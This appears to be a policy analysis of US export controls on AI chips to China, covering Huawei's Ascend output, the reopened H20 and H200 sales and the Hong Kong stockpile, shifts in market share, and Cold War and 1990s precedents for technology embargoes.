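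A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI accelerator draws hundreds, so Huawei will try LogicFolding in phones first. The first Ascend chip to use it, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack 1.6 nm-class dies in 2028, which would give its chips more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter, nearly four times as many as the Ascend 970.

Still, LogicFolding is one of the few routes that the controls leave fairly open. China has strong packaging companies, and YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its memory. Most of the bonding machines need no US license. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. The controls do restrict some of the tools for etching and filling the connections through each die, which Huawei will need more of if it goes beyond two layers.

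### Market share and data centers

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. If he is right, Huawei has largely won its home market, but it did this while the American and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales.

Even Huawei's flagship site is small by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimate that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to its computers and has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. China could build many such sites,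 but training one very large model requires chips that are in one place or closely linked.

China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Not all of China's capacity is suitable for AI, but it is over 40% of the American total, while Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. If Chinese companies could buy many more accelerators from abroad, they would have data centers to put them in.

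## H20 and H200: what happened when US sales reopened

The US government has twice allowed Chinese companies to buy American accelerators for their data centers. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules, and that December it approved sales of the far more powerful H200. Supporters argued that good American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology and slow the growth of rival Chinese chipmakers. A year later, few H200s had reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

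### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling to China. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also said US export policy had "already largely backfired", as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the case more bluntly in July 2025, telling CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

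The argument relies on two effects. Every chip Nvidia sells in China could be a lost order for Huawei. Developers who can keep using Nvidia's CUDA software also have little reason to help fix the faults in Huawei's software.

According to McGuire, the Trump administration approved H200 sales to China partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. He argued that Huawei was too weak to justify the sales because it could not make enough chips for the Chinese market. American sales would therefore mostly give Chinese AI developers computing power they could not get otherwise. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

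### From the H20 to the H200

The Commerce Department stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a license, and agreed in July to grant licenses. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. By December, McGuire said China was refusing to allow H20 imports.

On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 it began reviewing export applications individually, subject to security conditions. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

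The two governments then gave buyers conflicting instructions. Washington required them to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

Beijing eased its restrictions on H200 imports slightly that summer. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing issued import licenses case by case and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

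In practice that meant Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. Storing the chips there may have looked like a way to satisfy both governments, but Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them. At about 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need 420 megawatts before cooling, more than Huawei's Horinger campus can supply to its computers.

### How many chips arrived

| Stage | Number of chips |
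|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Beijing's reported limit on H200 purchases | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Reached the mainland | About 10,000 H200s each for several large companies, plus small indirect shipments |

The first two figures come from export records that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on November 19, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records mark the approved chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not show how many China received. The other figures come from unnamed sources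 in a Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The number approved looks about right. Washington had cleared 10 Chinese companies by May, and James says each could buy up to 100,000 chips, for a maximum of 1 million.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, published by AsiaOne, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, while a stockpile of 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile, Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters, or Reuters' sources may have exaggerated.

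Even a stockpile half that size would matter to Chinese AI companies. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide roughly two thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects from all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and the US government had issued new export rules the previous day. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, so the company can do without it.

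### Who sells AI chips in China

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed, and reopening sales did not restore it. Estimates of how far it fell differ, and several of the most quoted come from Nvidia and Huawei.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share | About 95% before the controls | "Zero" in 2026 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia's share | 66% in 2024 | About 8% in the coming years | Bernstein |
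| All foreign suppliers | 34% in 2025 | 21% in 2026 | TrendForce |
| Chinese chip suppliers | 46% in 2025 | 56% in 2026 | TrendForce |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% in 2025 | 23% in 2026 | TrendForce |
| Huawei's revenue from AI chips | $7.5 billion in 2025 | $12 billion in 2026 | Huawei |

*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Huang gave the 95% figure to the Associated Press. He was asking Washington to relax the controls, so he had an interest in making the loss look as large as possible. His "zero" also dates from before the deliveries of August 2026. TrendForce, which sells research to the industry, has less at stake. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's June forecasts, which put the combined Chinese share at 79% in 2026, up from 66% the year before.

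Huawei's $12 billion figure is a projection based on orders it had already received, including from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Eric Xu claimed in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but added that Nvidia's share was hard to measure and that he was relying on Huawei's own data, according to a company summary published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

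Xu's claim is plausible for the year, but Nvidia's sales in China came close to Huawei's as soon as it could deliver. Its $2.4 billion in quarterly sales there was four fifths of the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei expects to average from AI chips in 2026. The comparison is rough, because Huawei's sales are probably higher late in the year and Nvidia's Chinese sales may include chips now in Hong Kong.

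A large order could also prove the forecasts wrong. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. At list price, the order is worth more than $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's projected AI chip revenue for the year. If Nvidia delivers most of the cards and Beijing lets them in, Nvidia's share will be well above zero.

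### Would more sales have slowed Huawei?

US sales can take business from Huawei only if they exceed the gap between Chinese demand and what Chinese makers can supply. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would always choose an H200 over a Chinese chip. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese makers can supply about 1.1 million. The first 900,000 H200s would take no orders from Chinese makers, because buyers would still need every chip those makers could produce.

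BIS approved almost exactly that number. To halve the Chinese makers' sales in this example, Nvidia would have to sell about 1.45 million H200s. China would then have all 2 million H100-equivalents it wanted, instead of 1.1 million. Selling enough H200s to hurt Huawei would therefore give China much of the computing power the controls are supposed to deny it.

The demand figure is invented, but Huawei is short of chips, so McGuire's reply to the case for selling still looks right in the short run.

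Smaller sales could still push down the high prices Huawei can charge during a shortage, leaving it less money to invest, and make customers less willing to adapt their software to Ascend. That adaptation is already well under way for running models. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could tune its systems, but did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. The model's release in April 2026 brought Huawei a wave of orders.

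None of these effects can be large while Beijing limits imports, because it can cut the quota whenever foreign chips start to take too many orders. It could even allow imports to help Chinese AI companies through the shortage, then block them once Huawei can supply enough chips.

Washington has less bargaining leverage than before because Beijing has already chosen to go without most of the Nvidia chips on offer, even though Chinese companies would gain a great deal from more of them. Stopping H200 sales would now block only the limited number Beijing would have let in. This happened even though the compute gap is still enormous, so a wide gap does not guarantee leverage. Washington may have kept more leverage over what Huawei needs to make its own chips, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Beijing asked for in the 2025 trade talks.

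### Protecting Huawei or holding out for better chips?

McGuire thought the refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for more advanced chips. His main reason was that China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help.

The H20 fits this explanation well. China lost relatively little by refusing it, because a million H20s had about as much processing power as 160,000 H200s, and the US approved sales of the better chip within months. Huang's lobbying and the wider trade negotiations also contributed to that decision, so the timing does not prove that the refusal worked.

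In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of the H200 for training, while giving priority to Chinese processors for running models. A government trying to protect its chipmakers would divide the market this way, because Huawei's Ascend chips are already useful for running models but remain weak for training. The limits fit less well with the view that Beijing mainly wanted a better chip than the H20, because it should then have accepted the H200 in large numbers.

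Beijing may be refusing the H200 both to protect its own chipmakers and to bargain. Washington still bans the sale of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, and Chinese officials may hope that another refusal will bring another concession. Congress is close to writing that ban into law, which would provide a partial test. If it does and Beijing then lets in the H200s stored in Hong Kong, the refusal was probably in large part a bargaining tactic. If the H200s stay in Hong Kong while Chinese companies remain short of chips, protection is the better explanation.

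Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. One university's procurement result from October 21 lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Scarcity explains much of the rise, but buyers would not pay these prices if Chinese chips could do the same work.

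### If sales had never stopped

The reopening is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the United States had never restricted the chips. By the time the United States offered the H200, it had cut off Nvidia chips three times, and Chinese companies had spent years adapting to Huawei's hardware. They had good reason to expect another interruption, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 less than a year after its approval.

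Xu gave this uncertainty as a reason for self-sufficiency. In the Chinese text of his remarks, published in *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), he said China could not go on being sold a chip one day and refused it the next. Huawei's English summary says more mildly that Chinese people will not let others decide whether they have access to certain products. Xu has a commercial interest in this argument because Huawei sells the alternative, but his customers have experienced the interrupted supply he describes.

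The offer was also far from open trade. Each sale needed a US license, carried a 25% tariff and came with limits on where the buyer could use the chips. Deliveries lasted only about three months. Uninterrupted sales might have kept Chinese buyers loyal for much longer. Huawei had offered an AI chip since 2019, yet by Huang's account Nvidia still had about 95% of the market when the controls began.

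Beijing might have restricted imports eventually even without the American controls. It had wanted a complete domestic chip industry since 2014, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have made dependence on Nvidia look more dangerous anyway. Once Huawei's chips were good enough, officials could have imposed a rule on data centers like the 50% rule for chipmaking tools. The American cutoffs probably brought the restrictions forward, but the H200 sales cannot show by how much.

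## Earlier technology embargoes and how long they held

The broadest chip controls are only four years old, so evidence of what happens to an embargo over decades has to come from earlier ones. Western governments kept their fastest computers from the Soviet bloc for more than 30 years, and the bloc never caught up. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit computer exports to China, Russia and India, but had to raise the limit almost a thousandfold in eight years. After the United States tightened its satellite rules in 1999, a European company began selling satellites designed to avoid controlled American parts.

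### CoCom and Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its satellite states. Members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). CoCom added computers to the list in 1958 and controlled them for 36 years, until it ended in 1994.

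The CoCom embargo always had exceptions, but it was stricter about the fastest machines than about computers in general. By the 1970s European companies wanted to sell computers to the East. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington let Britain export its slower models so that Britain would stay in CoCom and hold back the faster ones. The Ford administration also let the American company Control Data sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. But Time magazine reported that Washington blocked the sale of Control Data's $13 million Cyber 76, which Moscow had sought for three years, officially for weather forecasting.

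The Soviet bloc responded mainly by copying. Moscow announced a family of computers called Ryad in 1967, and five Eastern European countries joined the project in 1969. The CIA thought the bloc made its final decision to follow IBM's designs that year. IBM had announced the first of those designs, the System/360, in 1964, so it was already five years old, and the bloc still had to learn to manufacture it. Copying gave Soviet users access to software written for IBM machines, but it meant that IBM would always be ahead.

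Soviet engineers used their own designs for their fastest computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, explains that Soviet factories could not match the best Western processors. Engineers tried to make up for this by linking many slower ones, much as Huawei now links its Ascend chips. They tried a wide range of designs but produced few machines that met their users' needs. The most powerful Soviet computer to reach series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, about ten years older, could do 160 million.

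The Soviet Union was no closer to catching up when it collapsed. In 1991 Russian manufacturers still could not make the equivalent of Intel's 386 microprocessor from 1985, according to a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences cited in Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). Johnston also reports that CoCom rated the best computers available from outside its member countries at 26 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The American and Japanese threshold for a supercomputer was then 195 MTOPS.

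It is harder to say how much of this lag the embargo caused. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked, although officials at the time complained constantly that it did not. Smugglers got some mainframes through, but Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which the bloc secretly obtained and used the most powerful Western computers. These machines were large, few in number and hard to run without the maker's help. Cappiello's history thesis, *Minding the Gap* (2010), argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy.

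The Soviet Union might have fallen behind even if it had been free to buy Western technology. Its planned economy gave factories little reason to improve their products, and it lagged in many goods that CoCom did not restrict. The embargo probably weakened its industry further. It also denied the bloc finished machines that its own factories could not replace, which is much easier to establish.

The embargo also burdened American exporters. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the system, estimates that about 40% of US industrial exports came to need a license. The United States usually set tighter limits than its allies did, so European and Japanese companies could take some of the orders. American computer makers still dominated the world market without the Soviet bloc, because customers at home and in allied countries were far more important to them.

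### The rising thresholds of the 1990s

Japan began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s. In 1984 the two countries agreed to coordinate their exports, at first by restricting about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and Washington soon had to raise it.

| Date | Threshold for civilian buyers, MTOPS | For military buyers |
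|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onward are for China, Russia, India and other countries that the US government considered a concern. Between February 1994 and January 2002 the threshold doubled about every 14 months. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

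According to Goodman and colleagues, such a threshold can be useful only if it is higher than the performance of the best computer that governments cannot track, yet low enough to block important military work that a buyer could not do on those untracked machines. In mid-1995 they put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, mostly in research and development, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defense against cruise missiles, started at about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would have satisfied both conditions.

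But the gap was closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Both groups of military uses would then be possible on computers that anyone could buy. New uses might need faster machines, but better software tends to reduce the computing power that an existing use requires.

The lower limit rose so fast because manufacturers had started to build powerful computers from ordinary microprocessors. Cray sold its huge machines directly and helped to run them, but the new workstations were small and makers sold them through dealers, so no single company always knew where they ended up. A buyer could often make one faster by switching it off and inserting more processors.

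Buyers could also link whole computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from Congress's audit agency, called the controls ineffective because clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the threshold at the time. An Indian computing center on the Entity List was openly advertising its own cluster design.

Washington gave up some of its control before technology forced it to. In 1998 GAO criticized the Stanford study for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The White House had justified it by naming ten companies whose servers would soon make that performance widely available, but GAO found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Clusters were also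 harder to run than single machines, and a Defense Department analysis had found them less capable. Computers at or below the new limit could already meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs.

Washington also raised the limit without its partners. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot block a member's exports. Its other members kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2002, when they agreed to match the American one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

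The controls held China back for a while. China started work on a Cray-style computer in 1978 and completed its successor, the Galaxy-II, in 1992. The Galaxy-II could do 400 million calculations a second, only 2.5 times as many as the Cray-1 of 1976. Goodman and colleagues judged in 1995 that China could neither build competitive supercomputers nor import the ones it needed. But Chinese engineers were already using Western microprocessors in their own designs, and a congressional inquiry later found that Chinese buyers were linking smaller imported computers together.

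Enforcement was also weak. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute, and China returned it that November. Russia reportedly evaded the license rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons center. By early 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers in China, where the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

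American companies complained that the rules were costing them sales. A Sun executive said in 1993 that US manufacturers were losing business to Taiwanese and Korean rivals outside CoCom. The concern was serious for workstations, which had a large market, but the losses on the most powerful computers were probably small. In 2001, exporters applied for only 16 licenses for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. They received 15, six of them for sales to China.

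### India's PARAM

When India asked to buy a Cray supercomputer, the United States refused only the model it had requested, the two-processor XMP-24. India settled for a lesser machine in October 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament the next month that this machine, the XMP-14, had identical processors but less capacity (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). The sale came with security conditions that kept most Indian scientists from using it. The sale contradicts the usual story of India's first supercomputer, PARAM, which is often cited as proof that embargoes backfire. In that story, India built its own supercomputer because the United States refused to sell it a Cray.

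India started its own supercomputer program the same year. A paper published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, attributes this mainly to delays in getting the Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could do the work themselves. The controls probably affected the program's timing and urgency, but they were not its only cause.

India's government set up a new organization, C-DAC, which produced the first PARAM supercomputer within three years. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that the project took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. India had spent little more than the price of one Cray and gained a design it could reproduce. A 1992 model with 64 processors had a peak speed of 1.5 billion calculations a second, and by 1995 customers in India and five other countries had installed more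 than 30 PARAMs.

But PARAM still relied on Western microprocessors, which anyone could buy because the controls covered powerful computers and not most of the parts inside them. C-DAC also needed more than a hundred software developers to write tools and adapt programs to the new design. Today's controls restrict advanced chips, the memory beside them and the machines that make both. PARAM is a good precedent for linking imported chips into a large system, but it offers little evidence about whether a country can learn to make the chips.

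India returned to foreign machines once Washington let it buy them. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that IBM installed a supercomputer in 1994 at an Indian institute with links to missile research and had roughly quadrupled its speed by 1997. When Cray came back to the Indian market in 1996, a former C-DAC scientist warned in Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* that buyers would neglect India's own program and that Washington might then block sales again. StorageNewsletter reported that, many years later, two Cray systems for weather and climate research became the country's largest supercomputing resource.

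India's experience suggests that renewed sales can win back customers when their government lets them buy. Beijing has obstructed purchases of the H200, partly because it has a much larger industry to protect than India had.

### Satellites after 1999

The satellite controls began with a 1998 House committee investigation into whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Congress then moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter munitions list, starting in March 1999. After that, foreign manufacturers that used American parts on the list needed State Department approval to launch from China.

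European companies already made good satellites, so China did not have to build a complete substitute. One company, now called Thales Alenia Space, designed a model to avoid the controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one for a Chinese operator in 2007. The rule therefore cost American suppliers some business but did not cut China off from modern communications satellites. Congress voted in late 2012 to let most commercial satellites return to the Commerce Department's rules, but it kept the restrictions on China.

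American satellite makers lost market share after 1999 and blamed the new rule, but other factors could also explain the loss. The telecoms crash that began in 2000 cut demand, European makers were improving anyway, and customers order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can change a company's share. The new European model is better evidence of the rule's effect, because without the rule its manufacturer would have had little reason to avoid good American parts.

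### Which conditions China shares

| | Soviet computing | Fast computers, 1990s | Satellites after 1999 | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the frontier | Fast | Fast, with ordinary machines catching up | Slower | Fast |
| Other suppliers | Few outside CoCom | Few for supercomputers, many for workstations | Several in Europe | None for EUV, more for other tools |
| Target's market and industry | Closed, with a weak chip industry | Small market for the fastest machines | Modest market, strong rocket industry | Huge market, fast-growing industry |
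| Unity among suppliers | Common list and a veto | US and Japan mostly agreed | US acted alone | Partial agreement, no veto |

Fast technical progress can strengthen or weaken an embargo. It strengthened the embargo on the Soviet Union, because a copy of a five-year-old computer was obsolete before the factory finished it. In the 1990s it weakened the controls, because ordinary products soon passed any fixed performance threshold. China's position has so far been closer to the Soviet one. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. A threshold that kept pace with those chips would rise about 48-fold in eight years, less than half the 127-fold rise in the computer threshold between early 1994 and early 2002.

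The most important difference from the 1990s may be what buyers want to do with computing power. Designing a particular aircraft or missile took a fixed amount of it, so a control on computers lost its value once ordinary machines reached that level. But the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to estimates that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. Restrictions can therefore still hurt a developer trying to train a leading model, even as the chips it can buy improve. Running an existing model, or guiding a drone with one, is more like the old military tasks, so controls on those uses are likely to lose their value much as the computer thresholds did.

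China has few alternative suppliers for the hardest technologies. The markets for EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory are at least as concentrated as the supercomputer market was in the 1980s. The market for etching and deposition tools is more like the one for satellites, since Chinese buyers can often find a usable non-American product. The closest modern equivalent of the uncontrolled workstation is probably the export-compliant graphics card, which Chinese companies have reportedly ordered in the millions.

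China's market is the clearest difference from the Soviet Union. Around 1990 a Soviet institute finished developing an advanced supercomputer but built only four because it could not find paying customers for more. Chinese toolmakers have plenty at home. China also has many competing companies, long experience of working with foreign suppliers and a large export industry. It can afford to replace products that the Soviet bloc could copy only in small numbers.

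Today's supplier countries are less united than CoCom was, at least on paper, since none can veto another's exports. But the United States depends less on agreement than it did during the Cold War. ChinaTalk notes that it was the only one of CoCom's 17 members to control re-exports, the sale of its goods from one foreign country to another. The foreign direct product rule extends that approach much further, although using it against allies could make them less willing to cooperate.

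Economic historians often argue that export controls rarely stop a technology from spreading for long. Britain, for example, banned exports of textile machinery until 1843, but mechanized spinning had reached America and continental Europe decades earlier. The Soviet case only partly supports this claim. IBM's design reached the bloc within a few years, and CoCom's members gave up trying to restrict ordinary personal computers in the 1980s, but the bloc still could not manufacture up-to-date computers after 36 years of controls.

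The 36-year embargo probably held largely because the Soviet economy was weak, which suggests that an embargo can last for decades against a country with weak industry of its own. China's industry is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was, so the Soviet case is a poor guide to most of China's chip sector. The comparison fits best for lithography, because China has no other supplier to turn to and its own machines are many years behind.

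## How past forecasts of China's catch-up turned out

Earlier embargoes offer only loose parallels, so most estimates of how long the chip controls will stay effective depend on forecasts of what Chinese factories can make. Governments and analysts have published such forecasts since 2015, and some can now be checked because their dates have passed. Chinese planners expected much more of their chip industry than it delivered. Western officials and analysts more often underestimated it, mainly because they misjudged how much it could do with the foreign machines and parts it already had.

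### China's 2015 targets

Beijing published an industrial plan, Made in China 2025, in May 2015, and a state advisory committee issued a detailed roadmap for it a few months later. In the roadmap, domestic output meets 49% of China's chip demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030, which implies about 60% in 2025 (CSET's English translation, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, 2020). Most accounts of the plan give its chip target as 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, but the roadmap has no such target for chips that year. Tiffert (2023), in *Silicon Triangle*, lists the 70% figure along with an interim goal of 40% by 2020.

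China almost certainly missed the 70% target, but the size of the miss depends on which chips count as Chinese. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) put chip production in China at $33.6 billion for the year, or 18% of a $183.0 billion market. That figure includes foreign companies' factories in China but leaves out the markup that design companies add when they resell chips made by a foundry. IC Insights, a research firm that used to publish the same report, estimated that including this markup would raise China's share of the world market in 2025 from 7.5% to about 10%, according to the South Korean trade publication The Elec. The same adjustment would raise 18% to about 24%.

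Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and deputy chairman of China's chip industry association, used a broader count, which rose from 13% in 2013 to 41.4% in 2022. At that pace it would have reached about 51% in 2025. Wei still considered the 70% goal out of reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*. The roadmap started from 41% in 2015, so it must have used yet another count. That count probably added the sales of design and packaging companies to those of factories, a method that can count the same chip more than once.

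IC Insights came much closer than the planners. In May 2020 it expected China's share to rise by five percentage points from 15.7% in 2019, in *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020). The following January it forecast 19.4% for 2025, in *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* (2021), one point above TechInsights' figure. Its dollar forecasts were much less accurate, but the errors mostly canceled out in the share. It expected $43.2 billion of production, 29% too high, in a market of about $223 billion, 22% too high.

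By the usual account, China did better on its target for chipmaking equipment. Press reports give the 2025 target as 30% domestic equipment, and the industry association put the actual share at 35%. But the association probably counted machines, and measured by spending, the domestic share was only 21% to 23%. The roadmap's chart also sets a higher target than the press reports suggest, with 50% for the tools that make 14 to 20 nm chips and 30% only for some advanced packaging equipment. China very probably missed the 50% target, because most Chinese tools still go to factories making older chips.

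China's planners wanted domestic immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023, but no factory used it, so it did not meet the goal. The first reports of production came in July 2026, at least a year and a half late. The EUV goal remains open.

The planners roughly met one early goal, which was to mass-produce 14 nm chips by 2020. SMIC was offering 14 nm production by 2019, though in small volumes. It has since moved well beyond 14 nm, the most advanced process the roadmap named.

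Official targets are only partly forecasts. In the preface to the Chinese original of *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术创新绿皮书* (2015), 国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会 described the roadmap as a guide for companies and investors and planned to revise it every two years. A target that is too high can still serve its purpose if it attracts money to the industry.

### 7 nm chips and the EUV prototype

Western expectations of SMIC are harder to assess because officials and analysts seldom gave dates. The October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese chipmakers back to technology older than 14 nm, which suggests that Washington did not expect SMIC to be making 7 nm phone chips in volume 11 months later. SMIC was already known by July 2022 to have made a simpler 7 nm chip for cryptocurrency mining, so the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro was surprising mainly for its complexity and the quantity SMIC could produce.

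In January 2021, Khan estimated that China was six years behind the leading edge. Khan did not predict that the gap would stay the same, but the estimate allows a rough test. With a constant six-year gap, SMIC would have reached 7 nm in 2024 and 5 nm in 2026. SMIC made a 7 nm phone chip in 2023, a year ahead of that schedule. But it still has no process as dense as TSMC's 5 nm, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip made on such a process in late 2028, more than two years behind schedule. SMIC did better against the schedule at 7 nm than at 5 nm because it could reach 7 nm with a method and machines that TSMC had already used.

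The EUV prototype reportedly appeared earlier than outsiders expected. TrendForce, summarizing Reuters, describes China as possibly years closer to self-sufficiency than previously thought, but cites no dated earlier forecast, so we can't tell how large the error was. A machine that produces EUV light in 2025 also does not contradict a forecast that China will not make chips in volume with EUV before the 2030s.

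### The 2025 Ascend estimate

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. He also warned that China was catching up quickly.

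Kessler's upper limit left no room for growth because it only matched what Huawei had reportedly made in 2024. Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year and was aiming for 400,000 chips of the 910 series, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Six months after the hearing, McGuire wrongly described 800,000, the high case for 2025, as double the highest public estimate. Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000 in September. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, four times Kessler's upper limit. Huawei has not published a count, so this comparison is between estimates.

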